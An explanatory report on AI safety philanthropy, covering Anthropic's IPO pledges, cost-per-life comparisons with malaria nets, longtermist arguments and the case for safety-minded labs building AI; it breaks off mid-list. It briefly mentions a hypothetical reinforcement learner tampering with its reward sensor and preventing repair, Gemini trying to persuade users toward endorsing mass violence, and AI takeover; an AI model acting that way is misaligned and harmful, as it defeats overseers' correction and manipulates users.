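# AI existential risk as a cause for effective altruist donors, and the conflict-of-interest objection to AI-derived money

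## Who the donors are and how AI made the money

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good. Shultz (2026) dislikes the movement, but in fairness to it, he quotes a definition from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes EA, about joining compassion with evidence and reason (*With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*). Effective altruists give to help very poor people, improve the treatment of animals, and prevent disasters that could end human history. Disaster prevention has become a higher priority over the years, and risks from artificial intelligence are now among the movement's main concerns, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report of November 2026.

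An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Donors who see such a risk in AI fund AI safety, which covers research into making AI systems do what people intend, tests for dangerous abilities, and work on laws and standards. They worry most about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some developers share this worry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and risk factors fill about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of its stock market prospectus, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

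Several of the largest donors to AI safety own or have owned shares in AI companies, and founders of those companies have promised to give far more. Critics object that such donors have a conflict of interest, meaning that a secondary interest, such as money or family, risks distorting their judgement about a primary duty. Critics often assume that the donors built AI, grew rich from it and then paid others to contain it, which is true of some donors but not of the couple who have so far paid for most AI safety work.

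### Old fortunes, founders' shares and staff pay

Dustin Moskovitz made his money as a co-founder of Facebook. In 2011 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched a foundation, Good Ventures, to give it away. Their effort led to Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It is the largest funder of AI safety, and Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of its money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, reports that Coefficient supported AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder. On that account, the couple cared about AI risk before they owned shares in Anthropic. They were early investors in the company and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025.

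Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the internet calling service Skype, has long given to work on AI risk. A June 2026 news story, *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, lists him among Anthropic's early investors.

Tallinn invested in Anthropic with money he made from Skype, but any rise in the value of those shares since then comes from AI. The term AI-derived wealth covers money whose value comes from owning part of a company that builds AI, however the owner first paid for the stake. Moskovitz's Facebook fortune mostly falls outside the term, though the distinction is not clear-cut, since Facebook's parent company, Meta, now has its own AI laboratory.

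Anthropic's co-founders had no earlier fortune of that size. They left OpenAI in 2020 to start Anthropic and hold founders' shares in it. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) names seven: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Several have ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei and Clark have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. Transformer notes, however, that the Amodeis have since distanced themselves from the movement.

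Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares. In May 2025, when investors valued the company at $61.5 billion, it offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares held by anyone who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. It opened a second sale in February 2026, worth up to $6 billion in total. Some staff therefore had cash to donate well before the company went public.

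The number of effective altruists among these employees is easy to overstate. Dagens PS, citing the Financial Times, reports that more than 60 current and former staff have promised at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can. That is equal to roughly 1% of Anthropic's present headcount of about 5,300. About half of the staff take part in the company's scheme for matching gifts of shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). This suggests that most people who have pledged shares have not made the movement's best-known promise. But headcount is a poor guide to money, because people who joined early usually hold many more shares and may well have stronger ties to the movement.

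Institutions can also hold AI-derived wealth. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to the frontier developer that makes ChatGPT, has an endowment of OpenAI shares, so its wealth rises and falls with the company's value. Anthropic has announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it calls roughly analogous.

### How shares became fortunes

This money comes mostly from the price that investors will pay for part of a company, and very little of it is a share of profits. Investors valued Anthropic at $4.1 billion in the spring of 2023, at $380 billion in February 2026 and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The company issued new shares during that time, so the price of each share rose less than the company's total value, though still enormously. Soon after the listing, investors were valuing the company at about 40 times its sales of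 the previous twelve months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. A buyer at that price is paying mainly for what AI may earn in later years, and the donors' wealth depends on the same expectation.

The estimated value of the founders' pledge rose quickly in 2026, though the pledge itself did not change. In January, Fore reported a Forbes estimate that each co-founder was worth $3.7 billion, which would make the pledged 80% worth about $21 billion for all seven. Transformer put it at $37.8 billion in March. In November, an Associated Press report carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL put it at $112 billion, based on the listing price of $83 a share.

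The share price also swung after the listing. The shares opened at $111.50, fell below $83 on 24 November and reached a low of $73.85 the next day. Many reports ended there, with the stock below its issue price, but it recovered within days. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives a record of $122.18 during trading on 3 December, and UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start* gives that day's close as $121.04. Between the low and that close, the value of the founders' pledge rose from about $100 billion to about $163 billion.

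Headline market values are a bad guide to these swings, so it is safer to compare share prices. The Straits Times gave a value of $1.5 trillion on 24 November at $82.78 a share, and finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026) gave $1.62 trillion at $121.04. Between the two reports, the market value rose 8% while the share price rose 46%. The first report implies about 18 billion shares and the second about 13.4 billion, probably because one count includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

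### What each promise amounts to

The co-founders' pledge is the largest sum but the least binding commitment. It is voluntary, and Dagens PS stresses that the founders can revoke it. Reports differ on whether it covers 80% of their wealth or 80% of their Anthropic equity, though for them the two are nearly the same. The Giving Pledge offers a precedent for doubt. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett used it to ask billionaires to give away most of their fortunes, and Fore notes critics' complaints that most signatories have yet to follow through.

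If the founders kept the promise and gave away four-fifths of their ordinary shares, they could still outvote everyone else on key corporate matters. A majority of the seven directs a single special share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on those matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which drew on a copy of the filing.

Employees' gifts work differently because the company adds to them. According to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, Anthropic contributes three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for every share pledged by newer staff. An early employee who gives up $1 million in shares sends $4 million to charity, which is a strong reason to pledge a lot. In its prospectus, Anthropic reserved more than 550 million shares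 to meet its obligations on pledges that staff made before 30 September 2026. The company is therefore more tightly bound than the founders, but its contribution still depends on employees going through with their gifts.

Pledging also gives employees influence inside the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes a Class E share that gives employees votes on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Class E shares carry no claim on profits. The matching shares are Class N, which has the same economic value as the ordinary stock but no vote until the holder sells it.

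Many of the gifts will pass through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that a donor gives to irrevocably and later recommends grants from. Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, including a company called Daffy. A busy engineer can make the gift and claim the tax relief now, then think about charities later. Money described as "given" may therefore not reach a working charity for years.

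The Public Benefit Fund is a commitment by Anthropic, which describes it as a new entity whose stake in the company increases as the company grows. The fund is to start with 5% of the shares, about 847 million, and Anthropic's board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value. UA.News puts the first threshold at about $124.50 a share, and the price came within 2% of that on 3 December. None of the fund's equity may go to lobbying or political giving.

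The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so moving shares into it does not transfer them to an outside party. They reach the public only when the fund makes grants, and Anthropic has said that it will explain the governance later. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, so the two are only roughly similar.

The table compares the sums at two share prices. The founders' $112 billion comes from the Associated Press. The other share values are each price multiplied by the number of shares that the reports give or imply. For employees' pledges, that number is derived from TechCrunch's estimate of $23 billion at about $95 a share.

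| Sum | At the listing price, $83 | At the close on 3 December 2026, $121.04 | Paid, bound or promised | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge of 80% | $112 billion | about $163 billion | Promised; voluntary and revocable | In stages, as sale restrictions lapse |
| Employees' pledged shares | about $20 billion | about $29 billion | Pledged; final once the shares reach a charity or donor-advised fund | For many staff, the bulk from spring 2027 |
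| Anthropic's matching shares | about $46 billion | about $67 billion | Company obligation that depends on the employee's gift | When the employee gives |
| Public Benefit Fund, 5% of shares | about $70 billion | about $103 billion | Company commitment, inside an entity that Anthropic owns | When the fund makes grants |
| All donors' AI safety giving in 2026 | about $1.6 billion | does not depend on the price | Grants for the year; an informal estimate | During 2026 |

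The four Anthropic rows total roughly $250 billion at the listing price, or nearly 18% of the company. That is close to the "roughly 20%" of its shares that Anthropic says it has set aside for public purposes. TechCrunch's lower total of $156 billion has circulated more widely. It counts the fund, the employees and the match at about $95 a share, but leaves out the founders. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) compares that total to a quarter of all American giving in 2025 and adds that none of it had been given as of 21 November.

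Unlike the other rows, the bottom row is a forecast for a single year, and its maker was slightly selective about which organisations to count. About $1.2 billion of it comes from Coefficient Giving and about $400 million from everyone else, so three-quarters of current AI safety philanthropy comes through an organisation funded mainly by a Facebook fortune. Contrary to the common picture, most AI safety philanthropy in 2026 does not come from AI money, though the Anthropic pledges could change that.

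### When the shares can move

A lock-up contract usually stops insiders from selling shares immediately after a listing, but Anthropic's lock-up is staggered. Certain employees and insiders could sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading, and more shares become available for sale after the company's earnings announcements. When finanzen.at wrote on 4 December, Anthropic had not yet reported a quarter as a public company, so none of these later releases had happened. KSL reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

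Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than 3.37 million shares, worth over $280 million, to the banks that ran the offering, a day after the debut. If the seven founders hold equal stakes, each Amodei sold about 1.4% of their stake. The sales raised cash but were not themselves donations.

AI donors may be slow to give their money away. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks the sense of danger and promise around AI should make this group quicker. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy and benefits when people open accounts there, says AI workers are already giving.

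Charities also remember Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who was one of effective altruism's main backers until his exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. He is serving 25 years for fraud, and groups that had counted on his grants never received the money or had to return it. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued in Transformer that gifts of Anthropic shares don't carry this risk, because employees earned them legitimately and nobody could claw them back even if the whole industry failed. He is right about money already given, but a charity that hires staff based on a pledge still risks the shares falling before the donor hands them over.

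### How much will go to other causes

There is no fixed division of the money among causes. Employees choose their own charities, and the founders' pledge, according to press reports, specifies what percentage they will give but not who will receive it. The donors' statements and giving so far suggest that the money will go to a wide range of causes.

Dario Amodei explained the pledge as a response to inequality and did not cite extinction risk as a reason. In the essay that Fore reports, he wrote that the danger was a concentration of wealth that "will break society", and that rich people had an obligation to help. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that at least one co-founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. The Public Benefit Fund may make large donations to ordinary nonprofits, pay money directly to particular groups of people, or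 respond to AI's effects on the labour market. The last of these concerns AI but not human extinction, and Anthropic had already committed $200 million to the subject.

Coefficient Giving also spreads its money across causes, and has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective altruism community. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities that help the world's poorest people, to $1 billion, saying it expects much more funding for such work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to grow. In 2026 it secured investments to build a supply chain for cheap mobile phones, which recipients need for its digital payments. Cameron Meyer Shorb of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animals.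 TechCrunch's interviews suggest that organisations linked to effective altruism and AI safety research will be the main recipients of the employees' money.

The informal estimate behind the table's last row includes a guess that about 17% of the founders' wealth will go to AI safety work that the estimator considers useful. On holdings of $140 billion at the listing price, that is $24 billion, or about a fifth of the pledge. The guess is one person's quick judgement and deserves little weight as a forecast, but the size of the pledge supports its general direction. At the 2026 rate of AI safety giving, the founders' pledge alone would last 70 years, so unless the field grows many times over, most of the money will have to go elsewhere or wait. Even a small share could still change AI safety a great deal, since one-tenth of the pledge is $11 billion, seven times what all donors are thought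 to be giving in 2026.

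## Why some donors put AI extinction risk first

In 2016, before Anthropic existed, Holden Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why Open Philanthropy was about to make AI risk a major priority. He ran Open Philanthropy for several years and now works at Anthropic.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy judged causes by three criteria that many effective altruists also use. Scale, which Karnofsky called importance, is how much harm or benefit is at stake. Neglectedness is how little money and effort the problem already attracts. It matters because sensible funders pay for the best projects first, so later money usually achieves less. Tractability is how much progress extra work would bring. Money is poorly spent on a vast problem that nobody can influence, or on a solvable one that governments already pay to solve.

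Karnofsky saw at least a 10% chance that by 2036 there would be "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected its effects to be good on the whole, but thought that people could misuse it, or that a system could pursue a badly specified goal in ways its makers had not foreseen. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely, but he gave the risk priority because an accident would be so bad and so few people were working to prevent one. At the time he knew of no other private funder of similar size with this focus, since Elon Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI.

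Karnofsky's biggest doubt had long been tractability, because the technology might be a century away and early work could easily prove futile. He changed his mind partly because researchers showed him problems they could already study. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A capable enough system might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then to stop anyone from repairing it. Tests might miss the problem, because a weaker system would never learn to do this. Karnofsky also thought that funding such research would produce experts who would be useful later, even if their first projects failed.

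### Multiplying by what is at stake

Karnofsky reasoned in terms of expected value. The expected value of an act is the sum of each possible result's value times its probability. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people therefore counts the same as saving ten people for certain.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. It supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, holds about 10 trillion stars and that 10 billion people could live around each. Every second of delay in settling it then loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. If the usable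 period is a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1% of that period, the same as avoiding a delay of 10 million years.

Longtermism is the view that people should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives, but they also use 10¹⁴, which assumes that 10 billion people live in each century for a million years and nobody ever leaves Earth. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would reduce that chance by a hundredth, or 0.001 percentage points. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, this would save an expected billion lives, or one per dollar. They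 estimate that saving a life with malaria nets costs about $4,000.

The result depends on moral assumptions that many people reject. Greaves and MacAskill accept that it fails if welfare matters even slightly less each year merely because it comes later. At a discount of 1% a year, the whole future counts for about as much as a hundred undiscounted years. They reply that almost all moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting.

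The argument from future lives may also fail on a "person-affecting" view, that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. On this view, people who never exist lose nothing, so their absence is no reason to prevent extinction. Greaves and MacAskill answer that an AI that took power, unlike an asteroid, might fill the future with other minds, whose lives could go well or badly. But this answer supports preventing bad rule by an AI more than preventing extinction, and it may depend on AI systems having welfare that matters morally.

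### Counting only people now alive

A donor can estimate the cost per expected life saved without counting future generations. The donor multiplies the reduction in extinction probability by the number of people alive, then divides the money spent by the result.

Suppose that $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. With 8.1 billion people alive, that saves 810,000 expected lives at roughly $1,200 each. Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound is a cut one-tenth as large, which would save 81,000 expected lives at about $12,300 each.

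GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average cost of $5,500 per life saved for the malaria nets GiveWell directed money to in 2022–2024. AI safety therefore saves more than four times as many lives per dollar as nets in the first case and less than half as many in the second. The two would be equal if the AI safety spending cut extinction risk by about 0.0022 percentage points, or one in 45,000.

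| Cut in extinction risk per $1 billion, in percentage points | Where the figure comes from | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | An informal estimate made in 2026 | 12 million | about $80 |
| 0.01 | The larger cut in the example | 810,000 | about $1,200 |
| 0.0022 | Break-even with GiveWell's figure for nets | 182,000 | $5,500 |
| 0.001 | Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound | 81,000 | about $12,300 |
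| 0.00000001 | A pessimistic case that Greaves and MacAskill call unreasonable | fewer than one | about $1.2 billion |

Nobody has measured the number in the first column, and the cost per life ranges from the price of a pair of shoes to that of a large hospital. The top row comes from the person who estimated AI safety giving in 2026 and is about preventing an AI takeover. Greaves and MacAskill's figures also include catastrophes that some people would survive. Treating all these outcomes as extinction makes AI safety look somewhat better than it should.

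The figure for nets is much more certain, though it also varies. GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million to charities in its 2025 year and estimates that the money will save 86,000 lives, or one for about every $5,000, even though some of the grants had other aims. The forum post *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?* quotes Gates as saying in 2025 that his foundation normally saves lives for $2,000 or $3,000. At $2,000 a life, AI safety would need to cut the risk by about 0.006 percentage points per $1 billion to compete. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, an online discussion among effective altruists, includes a break-even figure of $234 billion for cutting the risk by one percentage point, or about 0.0043 points per $1 billion.

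Counting years of life instead of lives would favor nets further. Bostrom assumed that each living person would lose about 40 years on average in a sudden extinction. Malaria mostly kills children under five. If a child saved by a net gains 60 years, the cut in extinction risk needed to match nets rises by half, to about 0.0034 percentage points.

Bostrom did a rougher version of this exercise in 2003. He concluded that someone who counts only present people should treat extinction risk as "a very important but not completely dominating concern". He also noted that advanced technology might let people now alive escape ageing, so anyone who cares only about them has a reason to want it soon. This is a reason against slowing AI down, though a longtermist would give it far less weight.

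### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities are guesses, as critics object. Greaves and MacAskill write that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for estimating the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They rely partly on a survey published in 2018, in which 352 AI researchers gave a median 5% chance of existential catastrophe from human-level machine intelligence. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes had given the same median. Collected estimates of near-term extinction risk from all causes range from around 1% to 50%.

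Some effective altruists give far lower estimates. One contributor to the movement's online debates guesses that there is a one-in-ten-million chance of human extinction in the next ten years. If that is right, a donor who eliminated the entire risk for $1 billion would save about 800 expected lives, at a cost of over $1 million each.

The surveys are weak evidence for a donor choosing in 2026. Both predate ChatGPT, and people who attend a conference on catastrophe are more likely than most to expect a catastrophe. Karnofsky worried that his circle was an "echo chamber". He tried to correct for this by asking 35 AI researchers to talk with him, and had spoken with 25 by the time he wrote. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, but a few well-known researchers who he thought might be sceptical declined to talk.

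AI has changed more than the surveys have. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the risks did not apply to the systems of that time. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) calls them "no longer hypothetical" and points to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can break into computer networks on its own. Founders Pledge has an interest in the cause, since it advises donors and runs a fund for such risks, but the change is real. It makes serious harm from AI much easier to believe in, though it does not establish whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 0.05%.

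Greaves and MacAskill answer that a donor does not need an exact probability, only good reason to think it is not tiny. For bed nets to be the better donation with 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, they have to assume a 0.001% chance of catastrophe and a 0.001% chance that $1 billion would prevent it. They think it unreasonable to be that pessimistic. This is a good answer for a longtermist, who has a lot of room for error, but a much weaker one for someone who counts only present people, because Greaves and MacAskill's own lower bound then falls below the break-even point.

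Asteroids are a useful comparison because astronomers can count them. Greaves and MacAskill cite a one in 150 million chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide will hit Earth in the next century, and a cost of up to $1.2 billion to find nearly all those that remain undetected. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, paying for the search does less good than buying bed nets, and the future would have to be much larger to justify the spending. The case for spending on AI risk appears stronger, even though it rests on guesswork and the asteroid case has better data.

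### Small chances of enormous outcomes

Maximizing expected value can lead to very strange choices. Suppose one option saves 1,000 people for certain, and another offers a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die for nothing. Philosophers call a willingness to take such bets fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

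They reply first that every rule for refusing long shots has its own absurd results. If each gamble in a series has a very slightly lower chance of winning than the one before but a far bigger prize, someone who takes the first gamble and refuses the final one must at some point turn down an enormously better prize because of a trivial drop in the odds. Second, they argue that the chances in the AI case are not so small. They put the chance that $1 billion averts a catastrophe at one in 100,000 or better, and people wear seat belts against risks of one in a million.

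That second reply works better for billionaires than for ordinary donors. On the same figures, a gift of $10,000 has a one in 10 billion chance of making the difference. Divided equally among the seven Anthropic founders, their pledge was worth $16 billion each at the listing price. A gift of that size would have a chance of about one in 6,000 if returns did not diminish.

Even when a donor counts only people alive today, a donation to reduce extinction risk is very unlikely to make the difference. With the larger risk reduction in the worked example, $1 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction. At GiveWell's average cost per life saved, the same money spent on malaria nets would save about 180,000 people, most of them young children. A donor who wants to be fairly sure of helping someone has a reason to choose nets, regardless of the expected values.

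### Whether anyone can tell if the work helps

Malaria charities can count deaths, but AI safety funders have no such feedback. If no catastrophe happens, they will not know whether their grants prevented one. Campos and Schiff explain in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that funders therefore use indirect signs of success. They choose those signs based on what they already believe about how AI becomes dangerous, so two careful funders can disagree about whether the same project did good or harm.

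Some of the work has results that outsiders can check. Founders Pledge made five grants totaling over $1 million in the first half of 2026. The largest was $500,000 to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked directly. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This improved a widely used product, but nobody knows how to convert the improvement into a change in extinction risk.

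Safety work might also make things worse. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs projects for the AI safety community, closed a core programme because it worried that it had helped speed up AI. Critics inside the field say Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI did so too. Greaves and MacAskill think it "overly pessimistic" to insist that safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. But they are answering a general worry about effects that nobody can foresee. Faster AI is a specific danger that people in the field already argue about, and a donor has to assess it for each grant.

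There may also be considerations that nobody has thought of yet. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help distant generations and might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without thinking of science. They argue that a donor can only act on the best assessment available now, and suggest that uncertainty may favour paying for research or saving money for later.

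### Whether the cause is still neglected

When Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with a focus on the safety of very advanced AI, and it spent under $30 million a year on it. Donors now give about $1.6 billion a year to AI safety, more than 50 times as much, though the two figures do not cover exactly the same work. If each doubling of funding reduces the risk by the same amount, an extra dollar now does about one-fiftieth as much good as it did then.

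Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness "crucial" to their argument for strong longtermism, and are not sure the view would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney accept that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and leave open whether a more expansive form is right.

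However, there is also more to fund than there was in 2021. Founders Pledge argues that regulators now have the authority to test frontier models but lack the staff and methods to do it well, so outside groups can be very useful to them. $1.6 billion is only about a thousandth of Anthropic's valuation when it listed. AI safety is still small compared with the AI industry, but the claim that hardly anyone funds it is out of date. If a large share of the Anthropic money also goes to AI safety, the case for giving more will weaken further.

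### Health, animals and the harms of today

Many critics think that worry about extinction takes money and attention away from people who are suffering now. *Against Longtermism* (2020), an essay on an earlier draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, describes strong longtermism as telling people to ignore any effects in the next 100 to 1,000 years. This overstates the view Greaves and MacAskill put forward in 2021. They deny that near-term benefits are small and claim only that the available long-term benefits are far larger. The difference may be small in practice, because a donor who accepts their view can begin by looking only at the far future, and a malaria charity is unlikely to rank first on that basis.

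Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, also funds global health. Its $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 is nearly six times what it first planned. According to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), much of the future funding behind that decision depends on the value of "some extremely volatile assets", which it does not name. AI shares may well be among them. Coefficient also thinks that AI, if all goes well, could make the world so much richer that it needs less health aid, which is a reason to spend on health sooner. Some of the money has already gone to a grant for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to which Coefficient contributed $212 million.

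Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health has for many years received much more money than AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He concedes that AI safety now gets the most emphasis. The gap may be closing, since Coefficient's AI safety grants for 2026, at about $1.2 billion, exceed its allocation to GiveWell. Both budgets have grown, so AI has not simply displaced health. Still, money spent on AI safety cannot also buy nets, and the work takes staff time as well. When Karnofsky made AI a priority in 2016, he was mainly committing senior staff time, which he said was scarcer than funds.

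A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does through bias, surveillance and lost jobs. Campos and Schiff describe a lasting division between researchers who study these problems, usually under the name AI ethics, and those who work on extreme risks. They also note that government papers on AI very commonly include long sections on ethics, so the older concerns have not disappeared from policy.

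Many donors put global health first, and GiveWell raised $616 million in its 2025 year. These donors may accept the method of comparing causes but doubt that $1 billion cuts extinction risk by as much as one in 45,000, or they may prefer to give where good evidence exists. Coefficient's leaders disagree about how much good evidence should count. One sees modest extra value in GiveWell's safer, better-tested grants because they balance riskier grants elsewhere, while a colleague thinks the ordinary cost-effectiveness comparison already accounts for this.

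Donors who put animals first reach their choice by the same method. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that work to reduce suffering on factory farms might do more good in the near term than malaria nets. They leave it out of their comparison because including it would mean weighing the welfare of one species against another's. A donor who gives even modest weight to a chicken's suffering could therefore accept much of their reasoning about cost-effectiveness and still fund work on factory farming instead of nets or AI safety.

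## The argument that AI is coming regardless, so careful builders should lead

Anyone who thinks that AI might end human history could conclude that nobody should build it. Several people who think so have founded AI companies instead. Their argument has four premises, in which "we" stands for any group deciding whether to build frontier AI:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
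2. How well it turns out depends on who leads.
3. Our entry does not add more danger than our leadership removes.
4. We will stay careful once we lead.

Conclusion: we should build.

The argument needs all four premises. If premise 1 is false, the group might reduce the danger by staying out. If premise 2 is false, the group gains nothing by leading. Premises 3 and 4, about the group's effect on the race and its conduct under pressure, could be false even if the first two are true.

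### Who has made the argument

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, put the first two premises to Elon Musk in an email on 25 May 2015 (reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and wrote, "I think the answer is almost definitely not." If AI was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", which became OpenAI. Under his proposal, a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, while staff would earn the sort of pay that start-ups offer.

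Altman's short private email gave no reasons for either premise. Later messages, which came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, explain a little more about why it mattered who led. In one indexed by The Tech Emails Files, the senders mention Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and say they share it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) Greg Brockman, another co-founder, hoped OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group" and get people talking about humanity winning instead of one company, according to *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*.

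The founders also thought about their own incentives. Altman proposed that five people govern the project, with a pay scheme meant to avoid conflicts of interest, and Musk agreed, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*. Emails published by OpenAI show that in November 2015 Altman was planning a nonprofit board and a bylaw on risky technology. Musk objected that giving staff Y Combinator stock along with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives".

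OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it had to work at the leading edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with another safety-minded project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. That promise fits premise 2, since a builder who cares only about the outcome should be willing to lose to an equally careful rival.

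Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and used similar reasoning, though the company is more cautious than Altman about inevitability. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says progress "might slow or halt", though Anthropic expects it to continue. The company would prefer the change to take centuries, but says people have to prepare for what they expect, not what they hope for. A passage quoted by the forum user kouteiheika, apparently in Anthropic's own words, states the argument more directly, describing the company as making "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused laboratories should be at the frontier. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei compared AI progress to a bus that nobody can stop but people can steer.

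Any number of groups can use the argument, as long as each trusts itself more than it trusts the current leader. OpenAI's founders used it because they distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders then used it to start a third laboratory.

### Whether AI is coming regardless

Premise 1 can mean that someone will eventually build powerful AI, or that powerful AI will arrive at the same time and in the same way whatever we do. Only the second, stronger claim implies that a builder is replaceable.

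Suppose a talented team's refusal to build would delay powerful AI by a year, though someone else would still build it. At the 2026 rate of giving, donors would fund another $1.6 billion of AI safety work in that year, and governments would have longer to prepare. A longtermist would see little loss in the delay, because in Bostrom's comparison even a wait of decades is trivial next to a small cut in extinction risk.

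Anthropic expects fast progress mostly because of scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the amount of computation used to train a model and how well it performs. In 2023 Anthropic expected the computation used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years. By comparison, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, used about 250 times as much computation as its predecessor, GPT-2. Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%.

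But scaling laws predict what more computation will achieve, and companies still have to decide to pay for it. Several of Anthropic's founders helped create the trend they expected to continue. They worked out scaling laws in 2019, used them to justify the expense of a much larger model, and led the training of GPT-3.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, thinks people give up on slowing AI too easily. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution:

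- American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.
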